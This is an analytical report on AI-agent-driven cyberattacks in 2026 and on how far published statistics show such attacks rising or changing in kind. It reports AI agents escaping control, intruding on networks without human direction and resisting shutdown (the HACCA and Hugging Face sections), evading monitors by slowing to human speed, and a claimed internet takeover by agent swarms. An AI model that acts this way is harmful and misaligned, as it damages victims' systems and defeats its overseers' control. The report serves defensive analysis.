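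The practices help victims less than developers. Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices ask developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders, but a small company that finds strange requests in its logs can't use that channel without knowing whose agent sent them. The division of duties between developers, deployers and users is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists it among the matters that need further work.

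### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considered what could happen if much stronger agents escaped control. Its report covers highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which could run a whole campaign as well as the best criminal groups or state hackers. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the same researchers, sets a minimum threshold for HACCAs, which must be able to do work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The article's example of a campaign on this scale is the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence took the security clearance files of millions of people.

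The Hugging Face intrusion met part of this description. With no human direction, agents chose the target, divided up the work and went from a single server process to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. But they were noisy, interfered with each other's work and lasted only days before Hugging Face stopped them. They did not show that they could stay hidden in a well-defended network for months.

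The paper predicts that governments will build HACCAs deliberately, and it describes three ways to lose control of one. A design flaw could make it drift from its objective, an adversary could take it over, or several agents could interact in ways nobody foresaw. OpenAI's agents are a small example of the last. The paper also notes that a system designed to defeat defences and keep operating under attack would be unusually good at resisting its own operators' attempts to switch it off.

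They worry most that an agent could spread into a military network and that the other side could mistake this for an attack on its nuclear command systems. They want states to promise not to use HACCAs against those systems, and they want senior officials to authorise high-risk operations. They also suggest that US intelligence agencies make gathering information on HACCAs a priority. Just Security's article on the summer's incidents applies similar reasoning to the programme that lets authorised companies hack foreign criminals. It calls for tamper-proof logs, a working way to shut agents down, and reports to Congress whenever an AI-run operation exceeds its permitted scope.

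## How to tell whether AI-run attacks are increasing

An analyst would need counts made the same way in at least two periods to check the FBI's December claim of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Hardly any such counts exist. The available numbers cover complaints to the FBI, accounts banned by AI companies, how quickly attackers exploit new software flaws, the caseloads of firms that help victims, and attack tools visible online. All of these can change for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks AI agents run.

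### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI. According to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, AI featured in 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million of $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%).

Most of that money went to fraudsters rather than people who broke into networks. Investment scams alone accounted for $632 million, about 71% of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The large share from investment scams helps explain why the average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

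PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that the FBI counted complaints that "contained references to artificial intelligence". The total would include a complaint about a cloned voice on the phone, and might include one about a scammer who promised profits from AI trading software. A complaint from a company whose network an AI agent had entered would be counted only if the person filing it suspected AI and said so. The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures might be too low.

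There is no earlier year to compare with 2025, which ended about six months before the release of ARTEX. The report on 2026 could allow a first comparison if the FBI counts in the same way. But victims who have spent a year reading about AI attacks will be more likely to mention AI, so the number of complaints that mention it could rise even if the crimes don't change. A separate figure for intrusions would be more useful than the combined one, in which a large increase in voice-cloning scams could hide a fall in intrusions.

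### Misuse that AI companies find

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Davison (2026) explains in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* that Anthropic wanted to see how well the security industry's existing catalogues of attack techniques still worked. The number of accounts does not measure the number of attacks, because one attacker may open 20 accounts, and Anthropic may ban an account before its owner has attacked anyone.

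A single annual total also can't show whether misuse rose or fell during the year. Monthly figures would help, but they would still depend on how many people used Claude and how closely Anthropic was watching. If a company's bans double in the month after it installs a better filter, the filter is the most likely explanation.

Published case studies are even less suitable for counting attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from hacking to biological misuse. Anthropic writes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. If a later report had twice as many hacking cases, that might only mean that Anthropic had found more cases worth describing.

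Only one of the misuse cases in the same document involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. That case was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The rarity of such cases is consistent with attackers' preference for cheap DeepSeek models in ARTEX, though the document covers only the people Anthropic caught.

### The time from a flaw's disclosure to its use

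When a software company announces a flaw and releases an update, attackers try to use the flaw before everyone has installed the update. Analysts can count the days between the announcement and the first known attack. If AI helps attackers turn announcements into working attacks, that number should fall.

The measure tracks speed, not how many organisations attackers hit. It includes only flaws that someone has detected attackers using, so it can also get shorter when defenders install better sensors.

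Leaving out zero-days, the flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, can make attackers appear slower when they have become faster. Suppose attackers first use three flaws one, two and nine days after disclosure, an average of four days. The next year, an AI agent helps them find and use a flaw like the first one before the software company knows about it, while the other two times stay the same. Excluding the zero-day raises the average to 5.5 days.

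Attackers may already be using at least one of the frameworks on CISA's list. Greig mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers apparently discovered a zero-day with Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia.

The FBI's under-three-hours figure is a different measure, because attackers can move that fast using a five-year-old flaw or just a stolen password.

### The Reuters survey and "Black October"

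People in the security industry started calling October 2026 "Black October" after a series of prominent breaches that they attributed to AI tools. Reuters then surveyed 16 companies that respond to incidents, make technology or sell insurance, and used data and interviews from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, describes the survey as the first global account of how breaches escalated that month.

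Most of the firms reported large increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. Individual answers varied more than that range suggests.

| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Regular customers' calls for response teams | Not stated | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | Three times as many |
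| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Three times as many, in a November blog post that gave no month |
| Cisco | Incidents | Average for 2026 | More than double |
| Kroll, LevelBlue, Booz Allen Hamilton | Incident responders' work | October 2025 | Up 72%, 60% and 27% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period | Up about two-thirds |
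| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41%, with severe incidents level |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat, with billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

SentinelOne reported its busiest month ever, and Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT also described increases, but none of the four gave a number of incidents.

Ten firms in the table compared their figures with October 2025 or a similar period, and the median answer was an increase of a little over 60%. This is a rough guide at best, because the article gives percentages without case counts. A rise from five cases to 15 would appear as the same percentage as a rise from 500 to 1,500.

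The result also depends on the period used for comparison. Comparing one October with another removes seasonal effects. Cisco's comparison with the 2026 average doesn't remove them, and its result would be different if the year had started quietly.

#### Requests and completed cases

When firms run out of staff, requests for help tend to overstate a sudden increase in attacks, and completed cases tend to understate it. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that on 29 October the company rejected as many victims as it had between January and June. A victim that Sygnia turned away might have called Kroll and then Cisco, and so been counted as a request at all three firms. A firm that is already full can't take on more cases, however many attacks there are.

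News can also prompt requests for help from security firms. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Anyone responsible for a site that used PHP had good reason to call a security firm that week, even if no one had attacked it. Most people associate the episode with "Black October", although the researchers were looking for flaws rather than breaking in. The Reuters article's account of the month also includes its largest theft, $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but doesn't describe what part AI played.

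#### The firms that disagreed

Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7 had seen an increase in minor intrusions but not in severe ones, and Beek described the increase as "a year-long climb in volume". If Beek is right, part of the seemingly sudden surge in October had been building for months.

The flat figure from Huntress is the most surprising, because the company had seen the ConnectWise attacker apparently enter 300 or more tenants. Huntress may have recorded the whole campaign as one incident, in which case an agent that breaks into 300 organisations adds no more to the count than a person who breaks into one. Other kinds of attack on Huntress's customers may also have decreased that month.

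Sophos handled about as many incidents as a year earlier but billed 23% more hours. Cases apparently took more work on average, which a count of incidents would not show.

#### What the survey shows about AI

Reuters did not report what share of any firm's incidents involved AI. The firms counted all breaches, and experts attributed the increase to freely available agentic tools. That fits the timing, since ARTEX became widely known in late September. But as EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) notes, the firms' accounts did not establish that AI caused the rise.

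Other summaries lost some detail. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, opened by reporting that breaches had "doubled since last year", which is the top of the range. Greig kept the range but presented it as a comparison with last year, although some firms had compared October with the rest of 2026. The Reuters survey is good evidence that many responders were much busier than usual, but it did not measure whether AI-run attacks had increased.

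### Counts of ARTEX consoles

The FBI's figure of over 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles dates from early November. By 4 December, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) had reported a count of 8,427 by researchers at Intezer, a security firm. Compared directly, the two figures suggest that ARTEX spread fivefold in about three weeks.

But the FBI's figure is the number of consoles visible at about one time, while Intezer's is the number of addresses where a console had appeared since 1 June, including those that had since vanished. If 1,000 operators each moved their console to a new address every Monday, a scan on any given day would find 1,000 consoles, but a count of all the addresses used over eight weeks would reach 8,000. ARTEX consoles do come and go quickly. Half of those in Intezer's data were reachable for eight days or less, and only 1,458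 stayed up for 30 days or more.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 | Early November | ARTEX consoles visible at about that time |
| 8,427 | 1 June to 24 November | Every address where an ARTEX console appeared |
| About 4,200 | The last week of that period | ARTEX consoles online during the week |
| About 4,200 | 23 November | Installations of 15 frameworks, mostly ARTEX |

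The two figures of 4,200 match only by chance. Intezer's figure covers ARTEX alone over a week, while the other comes from the Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), which describes daily scans for 15 frameworks. ARTEX made up about 70% of the installations those scans found on most days. On 22 November, that was roughly 2,600 installations.

Even the figures of 1,600 and 2,600 don't show a reliable trend. The FBI's number apparently came from Censys, and two organisations' scans can differ in the addresses they reach and the signs they accept as proof of ARTEX. Intezer looked for the small icon that a browser shows for the console, which is the same in every version, including renamed ones. A scan for the name "ARTEX" would miss some of the renamed versions.

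#### A trend within one set of data

Intezer's data, taken on their own, support an upward trend. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Intezer used the same method throughout, and the increase is far too large to be explained by counting consoles twice when they moved.

The number of ARTEX consoles was already growing before the withdrawal, though The Hacker News presents the growth as the opposite of what the withdrawal was meant to achieve. Subtracting the 7,596 later consoles from the total leaves 831 from before the withdrawal. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 must have appeared in September and the first week of October, when the attacks on South Korean banks were making ARTEX famous. That publicity may have mattered more than the withdrawal.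 An English translation that appeared on GitHub the day of the withdrawal also made the tool easier to adopt outside China. By 24 November, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times as many as the FBI reported for the original.

#### From installations to attacks

These counts have the same limits as Censys's count. Many of the 8,427 consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and neither Intezer nor Shadowserver says what share. The FBI thought the true total was probably much higher than scans can show.

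Shadowserver has some evidence of what the visible installations do from its honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record their behaviour. Between 9 and 23 November, the honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks. That is about 2% of the 4,200 installations Shadowserver counted on one day, and a smaller share of all those online at some time in the two weeks. Most of the rest may never have attacked anyone. They may also have attacked through other addresses, or chosen specific victims and never reached a decoy.

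It would be a mistake to track only ARTEX, because if attackers switch to another tool, the ARTEX count will fall even though the attacks continue. In the week to 23 November, the number of PentAGI installations visible in the scans fell from over 400 to below 200, while AntiFox, a renamed version of ARTEX, grew from a handful to around 200. On the last day, a framework called PentestCode tripled to over 600 and accounted for most of the rise in the total.

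### The federal breaches of autumn 2026

Greig lists nine federal bodies that disclosed breaches in the weeks around CISA's alert. The public evidence for a link to AI varies widely among these breaches, so the list is not a reliable count of AI-run attacks on the government.

The incidents **officially tied to AI tools** are those behind the CISA and FBI warnings. The warnings don't name the victims, so the public can't identify the breaches with the strongest official evidence.

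**Press reports have tied some breaches to AI tools.** Otto's article on the Countershift campaign reported links between ARTEX and breaches of the CIA and the Treasury. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported that AI was used in recent penetrations of US and Canadian systems. Such reports can rest on good sources inside the government, but readers cannot check what those sources saw.

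The other seven incidents on Greig's list, disclosed in the same weeks, involve the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the US Courts and the FBI. Greig doesn't individually connect any of them to an AI tool. Until an agency or a well-sourced report does, their timing is the only reason to count them as AI-related.

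CISA's alert refers to agencies of the federal civilian executive branch, which rules out matches with the Defense Department and the courts, and probably with the two intelligence bodies. CISA's incidents could include those at Treasury, Transportation, Justice, Agriculture and the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department.

Some of November's disruptions weren't known to be attacks. By early December, according to Skinner, officials had put most of them down to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department had reported a cybersecurity incident. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that on 16 November hackers put malicious code into the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Equifax, through a company that helps to run the sites. That attack has not been publicly linked to ARTEX.

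Other governments have been more specific. Kobie reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. An analyst can use a statement like that to place a named breach in the first category, even if the evidence stays secret.

The date of disclosure is a poor guide to when an attack began. Anthropic's accidental intrusions began in April, but a chart of discoveries would show a sudden increase in July. A breach that a department announced in November may have begun before ARTEX existed.

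### How better detection can look like growth

Investigators' growing ability to recognise AI is probably the largest source of error. Before July 2026, nobody could search a victim's logs for traces of ARTEX. By mid-November, the FBI and several companies had published lists of those traces. A responder who found an odd burst of requests in March would probably have blamed a script, but by November would have known to look for an agent.

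In an invented example, responders handle 100 breaches one October and label two as AI-run. The next October they handle 160 and label 48 as AI-run, a 24-fold increase in labelled breaches. To find out how much AI-run attacks increased, an analyst has to divide each month's labelled count by the share of AI-run breaches that the responders recognised that month.

Suppose responders recognised 10% of AI-run breaches in the first year and 60% in the second. The two cases labelled in the first year would then represent 20 real ones, and the 48 labelled in the second would represent 80, so AI-run breaches would have become four times as common. If responders recognised only 5% in the first year, the real number would have doubled, from 40 to 80. The table adds two more extreme assumptions about the first year and keeps recognition in the second year at 60%.

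| Share recognised in the first year | AI-run breaches | Growth | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 3, then 80 | 24-fold | About 97, then 80 |
| 10% | 20, then 80 | Fourfold | 80, then 80 |
| 5% | 40, then 80 | Twofold | 60, then 80 |
| 2.5% | 80, then 80 | None | 20, then 80 |

The same 50 labels could reflect a very large increase in AI-run breaches or no increase. The total number of breaches helps narrow this down. In the last row, breaches without AI would have had to quadruple in a year, which would itself need explaining. In the 10% row, AI accounts for the whole increase of 60 breaches, and in the 5% row, it accounts for 40 of the 60.

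The small number of early cases adds uncertainty. If the responders had happened to recognise three cases in the first year instead of two, the estimate in the 10% row would start from 30 instead of 20. Mislabelled cases would also distort the estimate. If scripts had carried out 12 of the 48 later cases, the remaining 36 would represent 60 AI-run breaches instead of 80.

Counts of AI-run attacks can also be too low, because careful attackers remove the labels that reveal AI use. A drop in identified cases during 2027 might therefore mean that attackers had become better at hiding it.

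Better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole increase in the autumn of 2026. Intezer could apply the same test to stored data from every month, so its count of consoles does not depend on whether anybody was looking for ARTEX in August. Most responders' total caseloads also rose, and those don't depend on recognising AI. Attacks using ARTEX cannot have happened before its release. AI-run attacks very probably increased between the summer and November, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they doubled or grew twentyfold.

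### Data that would give a sound trend

A reliable trend requires the same organisations to report every month, so that new customers or members don't raise the total. CISA is well placed to produce one for federal civilian agencies because it already monitors their networks. Insurers could do something similar for businesses by calculating breaches per thousand policyholders. The unfinished federal reporting rule would eventually cover far more organisations, but its first-year totals would mainly reflect how many had started to comply.

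Analysts should count attempts and compromises separately, because AI agents make attempts so easy that they could grow tenfold while compromises barely changed. According to The Hacker News, CrowdStrike linked the group Vapor Panda and ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, and the attackers planted malware at nine of them, under 5%. EconoTimes, citing its own earlier article, gives a Swiss total of five confirmed AI-agent attacks, four of them successful. The Swiss success rate may be higher because CrowdStrike counted every organisation the group targeted, whereas a government is more likely to hear about and confirm an attack that worked.

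Honeypots are a good way to track attempted attacks. Shadowserver could hold the number of targets constant by keeping the same decoys in place, and count the attacks on them from AI frameworks each month. For compromises, investigators would record when each intrusion began, the victim, and who made the main decisions at each stage. They would count a campaign against 300 organisations as one campaign and 300 victims.

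AI companies could publish how many accounts per million users they ban for hacking, and when they changed their monitoring. If bans fell while attacks on honeypots rose, that would be a hint that attackers had moved to downloadable models.

To correct for improvements in detection, investigators can re-examine a random sample of old cases with current methods. If they find that five of 50 breaches from October 2025 that nobody labelled as AI-run actually were, they can estimate how many they missed that year. This works only where victims kept their logs. Authorised testers can also carry out a known mixture of AI-run and ordinary attacks on real networks, without telling the responders which is which, to see how many the responders label correctly.

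If CISA wants to keep exact totals from attackers, it could instead publish an index, with the first month set at 100, after a three-month delay.

The most useful addition would be the cases in which investigators looked for AI and found none, or couldn't decide. Suppose CISA reported that, of 200 compromises it examined in one month, 30 were AI-run, 90 were not and 80 were unclear. The AI-run share would then be between 15% and 55%, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved an agent. If the range a year later were 60% to 80%, the share would have risen regardless of what happened in the unclear cases, provided that investigators had judged the clear ones correctly.

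## Judging whether AI brings new kinds of attack or only faster ones

Even with a reliable count of AI-run attacks, officials would not know what defenders should do about them. If agents only carry out familiar attacks faster and against more targets, organisations can protect themselves with the measures agencies have recommended for years, applied more promptly and thoroughly. If agents can attack in ways those measures don't cover, a company could follow every recommendation and still lose its customer database.

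CISA said in its November alert that agentic frameworks add speed and scale to attacks but do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they target. Microsoft and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, had already said much the same, according to *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### The British alert

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion on 24 November. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* argues that attackers are exploiting known weaknesses more quickly. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September but no new weaknesses among those attackers were exploiting. The NCSC also thought the tools the agents used gave a typical attacker nothing they couldn't already get.

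The NCSC nevertheless described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". The individual tools are old, but an agent works through them faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns from each failure and costs little to run. The agency gave the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

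According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is strong evidence about the attacks of autumn 2026 but weaker evidence about what agents can do, because an attacker who finds a working password in an old file has no reason to look for an unknown flaw. As long as many organisations leave easy ways in, most successful attacks will use them, whatever else the agents can do.

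### Cairn and the zero-day

The best evidence that AI does more than speed up attacks comes from Amazon. On 10 September, its researchers found a server, accessible without a password, that was running Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework. They could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the operator supplied the network addresses of universities in East Asia and told the agents to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents then planned and adjusted their own steps.

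Most of the attempts failed. In one, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours without success, even after trying Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. In another, they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations for 80 real users. The only successful attempt Greig reports used a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for marking up medical images.

The flaw was a path traversal bug, which lets an outsider reach folders that should be off limits. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files anywhere on the server in about 11 minutes. The whole operation lasted roughly 48 hours. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* adds that they gained full control of the server only later, so the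 11 minutes cover one stage of the intrusion. The operator then directed the agents into a second university's network. Amazon inferred that the attacker used the same flaw there, so this is less certain than Greig's account suggests.

#### Whether it was a zero-day

Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, though some reports call it an "apparent" or "possible" one. Its researchers found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. Their search can't rule out that someone else knew about the flaw privately, but it would still be a zero-day, because the program's developers fixed it only after Amazon contacted them.

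Outsiders have a harder time confirming that the agents discovered the flaw without help, because they have to rely on Amazon's reading of the prompts and output. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China. It based the link partly on the language of the prompts and the server's time zone, both of which are easy to fake.

#### What was new about it

Taken literally, CISA's statement that the frameworks don't change which flaws attackers target is wrong in this case. The agents tried an old flaw and then passwords, and both attempts failed. They succeeded with a flaw that no security update could have fixed at the time. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA later added the flaw to its list and that federal agencies received instructions to fix it.

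CISA's statement holds up better as a description of attacks in general. Path traversal is a familiar type of mistake, and human attackers find zero-days too. MONAI Label is also specialist software that probably gets far less scrutiny than Windows. The case shows that agents can find an unknown flaw in a program of this kind, but not that they can do so reliably or in software that thousands of experts have already examined.

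The more important change may be in how much skilled work an attack takes. Finding a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day, used to take an expert's time, so attackers had good reason to save zero-days for valuable targets. If an operator can get one by typing a short goal and waiting, installing updates promptly will protect organisations from a smaller share of attacks. Other familiar measures would still help. For example, a university could contain an attack on a flaw it had never heard of by keeping its image-marking program off the public internet or limiting what the program's server could reach.

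The Record reported a related concern from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. He expects AI to uncover many hidden flaws in a short time, causing a "patch wave" of updates that organisations will have to install quickly. Each flaw would be ordinary, but an IT department that can safely test and install 20 updates a week, for example, would fall behind if 60 arrived.

### Code written during an attack

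Otto reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency described a different kind of novelty in the DeepSeek Harness campaign. The campaign's six agents sometimes wrote malicious code on the spot to get past security tools. They also used the first machine they breached to reach systems with no direct connection to the internet.

Moving from the first compromised machine to others is ordinary lateral movement. Code written for a single victim is more of a problem, because some security software detects malicious files by matching them against files seen before, and a new file won't match. But attackers have altered their code to avoid recognition for decades, and defenders responded by also monitoring what programs do. If new code copies the parcel company's customer records to an unknown address, a tool that monitors for unusual copying can still catch it. The Italian account is therefore a good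 reason not to rely on file recognition alone, which was already weak protection.

Google's findings mostly concern speed. In October, Google and its security firm Mandiant wrote of "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's page on ARTEX. Greig adds that Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies and found it good at getting from a target's network address to the attacker's objective. Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that a framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself. That is a considerable ability, but it is separate from discovering flaws, and an agent can use it on flaws that are already public.

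Eyal Sela of the security firm Gambit told Greig that Cairn is more significant than ARTEX because it is a general-purpose tool. It isn't designed specifically for hacking, so its approach to a problem is harder to predict. Sela had studied a criminal group that used Cairn to break into online retailers. If he is right, defenders who learn to spot ARTEX by its usual sequence of steps may have less success spotting Cairn that way, even when both use the same techniques.

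Judging novelty by technique can miss changes in how an attack is carried out. Anthropic expects the techniques an attacker requests from a model to become a less reliable guide to how dangerous the attacker is. It thinks the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it link stages of an attack together, will matter more. Its example is the GTG-1002 campaign, which received the maximum risk score of 100 although it did not use an exceptional number of techniques. An analyst who compared that campaign with a catalogue of known methods could correctly report no new ones, but miss that software was now doing most of the work of linking them together.

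### Alerts from other governments

The Canadian, Swiss and German statements of November add evidence about the speed and number of attacks, but little about new methods. The Canadian cases that Greig reported matched the FBI's under-three-hours figure, and Cornelißen notes that Canada also confirmed intrusions into government networks. The Swiss finding was about who did the work, and Claudia Plattner used the word "avalanche" to warn about the number of attacks.

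The governments agree that AI makes existing methods of attack faster, but their assessments are only partly independent. Canada contributed to CISA's alert, and CISA links to the Canadian and British alerts.

### When speed is enough to defeat a defence

A faster attack can defeat some defences even if its methods are not new, because those defences depend on a person reacting before the attacker finishes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, quotes him and concludes that people alone cannot respond in time to an intrusion that goes from foothold to data theft in minutes.

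In a hypothetical case that illustrates the limit, an intruder gets into a minor account at the parcel company at 14:00 and sets off an alert.

- **14:15** An analyst finishes another job and opens the alert.
- **14:35** The analyst concludes that the break-in is real and calls a manager.
- **15:35** After an hour of discussion, the manager agrees to take the customer database offline, which will stop deliveries.
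- **15:40** The database is offline.

The response takes 100 minutes. A human intruder would need six hours to get from the minor account to a complete copy of the database. The table compares that intruder with agents that take the same steps faster, and adds a second defence in which software disconnects the database two minutes after the alert.

| Intruder | Finishes copying | People respond by 15:40 | Software responds by 14:02 |
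|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20:00 | In time, by more than four hours | In time |
| Agent, three times as fast | 16:00 | In time, by 20 minutes | In time |
| Agent, four times as fast | 15:30 | Too late, by 10 minutes | In time |
| Agent, 30 times as fast | 14:12 | Too late, by 88 minutes | In time |

The company still keeps its data when the attack is three times faster but loses it when the attack is four times faster, though the methods are the same in every row. A large enough gain in speed can therefore defeat a defence that depends on human response time. The company would have no warning that it was near the limit, because its response would have worked every time until then.

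The real cases are difficult to place on this scale. Three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access is longer than the parcel company's 100 minutes, but some of that time passes before any alert. The 11 minutes in the MONAI Label attack are shorter than the wait before the analyst opened the alert. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, similarly told reporters that an agent that finds and uses a zero-day in minutes finishes before many security teams can assess an alert by hand. But those 11 minutes were the fastest part of a two-day operation. The failed 16-hour attempt averaged one action every six and a half minutes, a pace a person could easily keep up for an afternoon but not all night.

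Defenders can regain some of the time if an attack is noisy enough to detect early. Martin reports that the NCSC finds the frameworks easy to detect, at least until someone designs one for stealth. If the agent in the third row had set off an alert while scouting, half an hour before it got in, the company would have disconnected the database at 15:10 and kept its data. But most companies see suspicious scouting every day and could not shut down a database each time.

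#### Defences that don't depend on the clock

Speed helps an attacker little against a measure that blocks the attack outright. If a database requires a physical security key at login, an agent that works 30 times as fast as a person still can't log in without the key. But the agent can use the time it saves to look for a way around the key, which is why CISA mentions the greater variety of routes that attackers try. A company gains little from requiring the key if it has forgotten to secure many other routes to the database.

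The automatic responses in the table's last column work against every intruder in the example, but they also stop deliveries needlessly if a burst of ordinary month-end activity sets off the alert. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can and that autonomous defensive systems are too immature to rely on. Cairn's operator lost very little when the agents failed for 16 hours, but a defensive agent that wrongly disconnected a hospital's records for that long could hurt people.

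#### What greater scale changes

A larger number of attacks can also overwhelm human defenders, even if no single attack is faster. Suppose the company's analyst can check four alerts an hour and normally receives three. If agents raise the number of alerts to 12 an hour, the backlog grows by eight an hour. After three hours, 24 alerts are waiting, and the next one will wait six hours. Even an intruder working at human speed would then finish before the analyst checked the alert.

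Roth's broader argument, as Zorz tells it, is that cheap agents change which targets attackers examine closely. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else faced mainly crude automated scans. An attacker can now have an agent examine a small firm's old code, forgotten web addresses and even archived copies of its website. A firm that was safe because skilled attackers ignored it loses that protection, even though every technique in the attack may be 20 years old. Roth's remedy is "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to what people need for their work.

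### The sceptics

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects the views of security professionals who think established controls can manage most of the danger. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne took the summer's incidents seriously but objected to the "magical thinking" that an AI able to hack everything would control everything. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argued that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour. He accepted that these controls would reduce capability and speed somewhat, which he called a familiar trade-off in security.

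Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, persist or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said the most capable models could not copy themselves onto ordinary computers because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers.

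These are good objections to predictions of runaway AI, the subject of most of the interviews, but they apply less to criminals using ARTEX. Tait's point about hardware, for instance, doesn't apply when a person rents access to a cheap model and uses it to attack a bank. The interviews also date from mid-September, when Martin could still report that software makers were issuing updates at a record rate without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC described such a rise. The sceptics' central claim still stands, since both the NCSC and CISA continued to recommend the established controls after seeing the attacks.

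Others expect those controls to fail. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, argued that AI might find so many flaws in basic software that the industry would have to rebuild it. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, described agents at his new company, Armadin, that can evade a computer's security software in under an hour and slow down to human speed when defences monitor for unusually fast activity. If attackers had agents like that, the advice to look for bursts of activity would be much less useful.

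Both men were working for security companies at the time, and Mandia was describing his own firm's agents. Stamos also acknowledged in March that AI's progress in finding flaws had not yet extended to writing attacks that get past the protections in modern processors. The MONAI Label attack did not test this, because an attacker can exploit a path traversal bug without defeating those protections.

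### Whether beginners can run the tools

Italy's agency wrote that the frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach that traditional hacking rarely achieved. That would change who can attack, even without any new technique. Ian Gray of Flashpoint gave Otto a less alarming assessment: "What criminals are still figuring out is how to run them." The software is free, but an operator still needs a suitable model, a server and enough knowledge to notice when the agents go wrong.

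The two accounts describe different people. Italy saw attackers who had a framework working, while Gray described forum users asking for tutors. People who never get the software running don't appear in an agency's case files, so investigators tend to overestimate how easy it is to set up. Setup would be less of an obstacle if the hosted attack services that Gray expects appeared.

### The NCSC's second post

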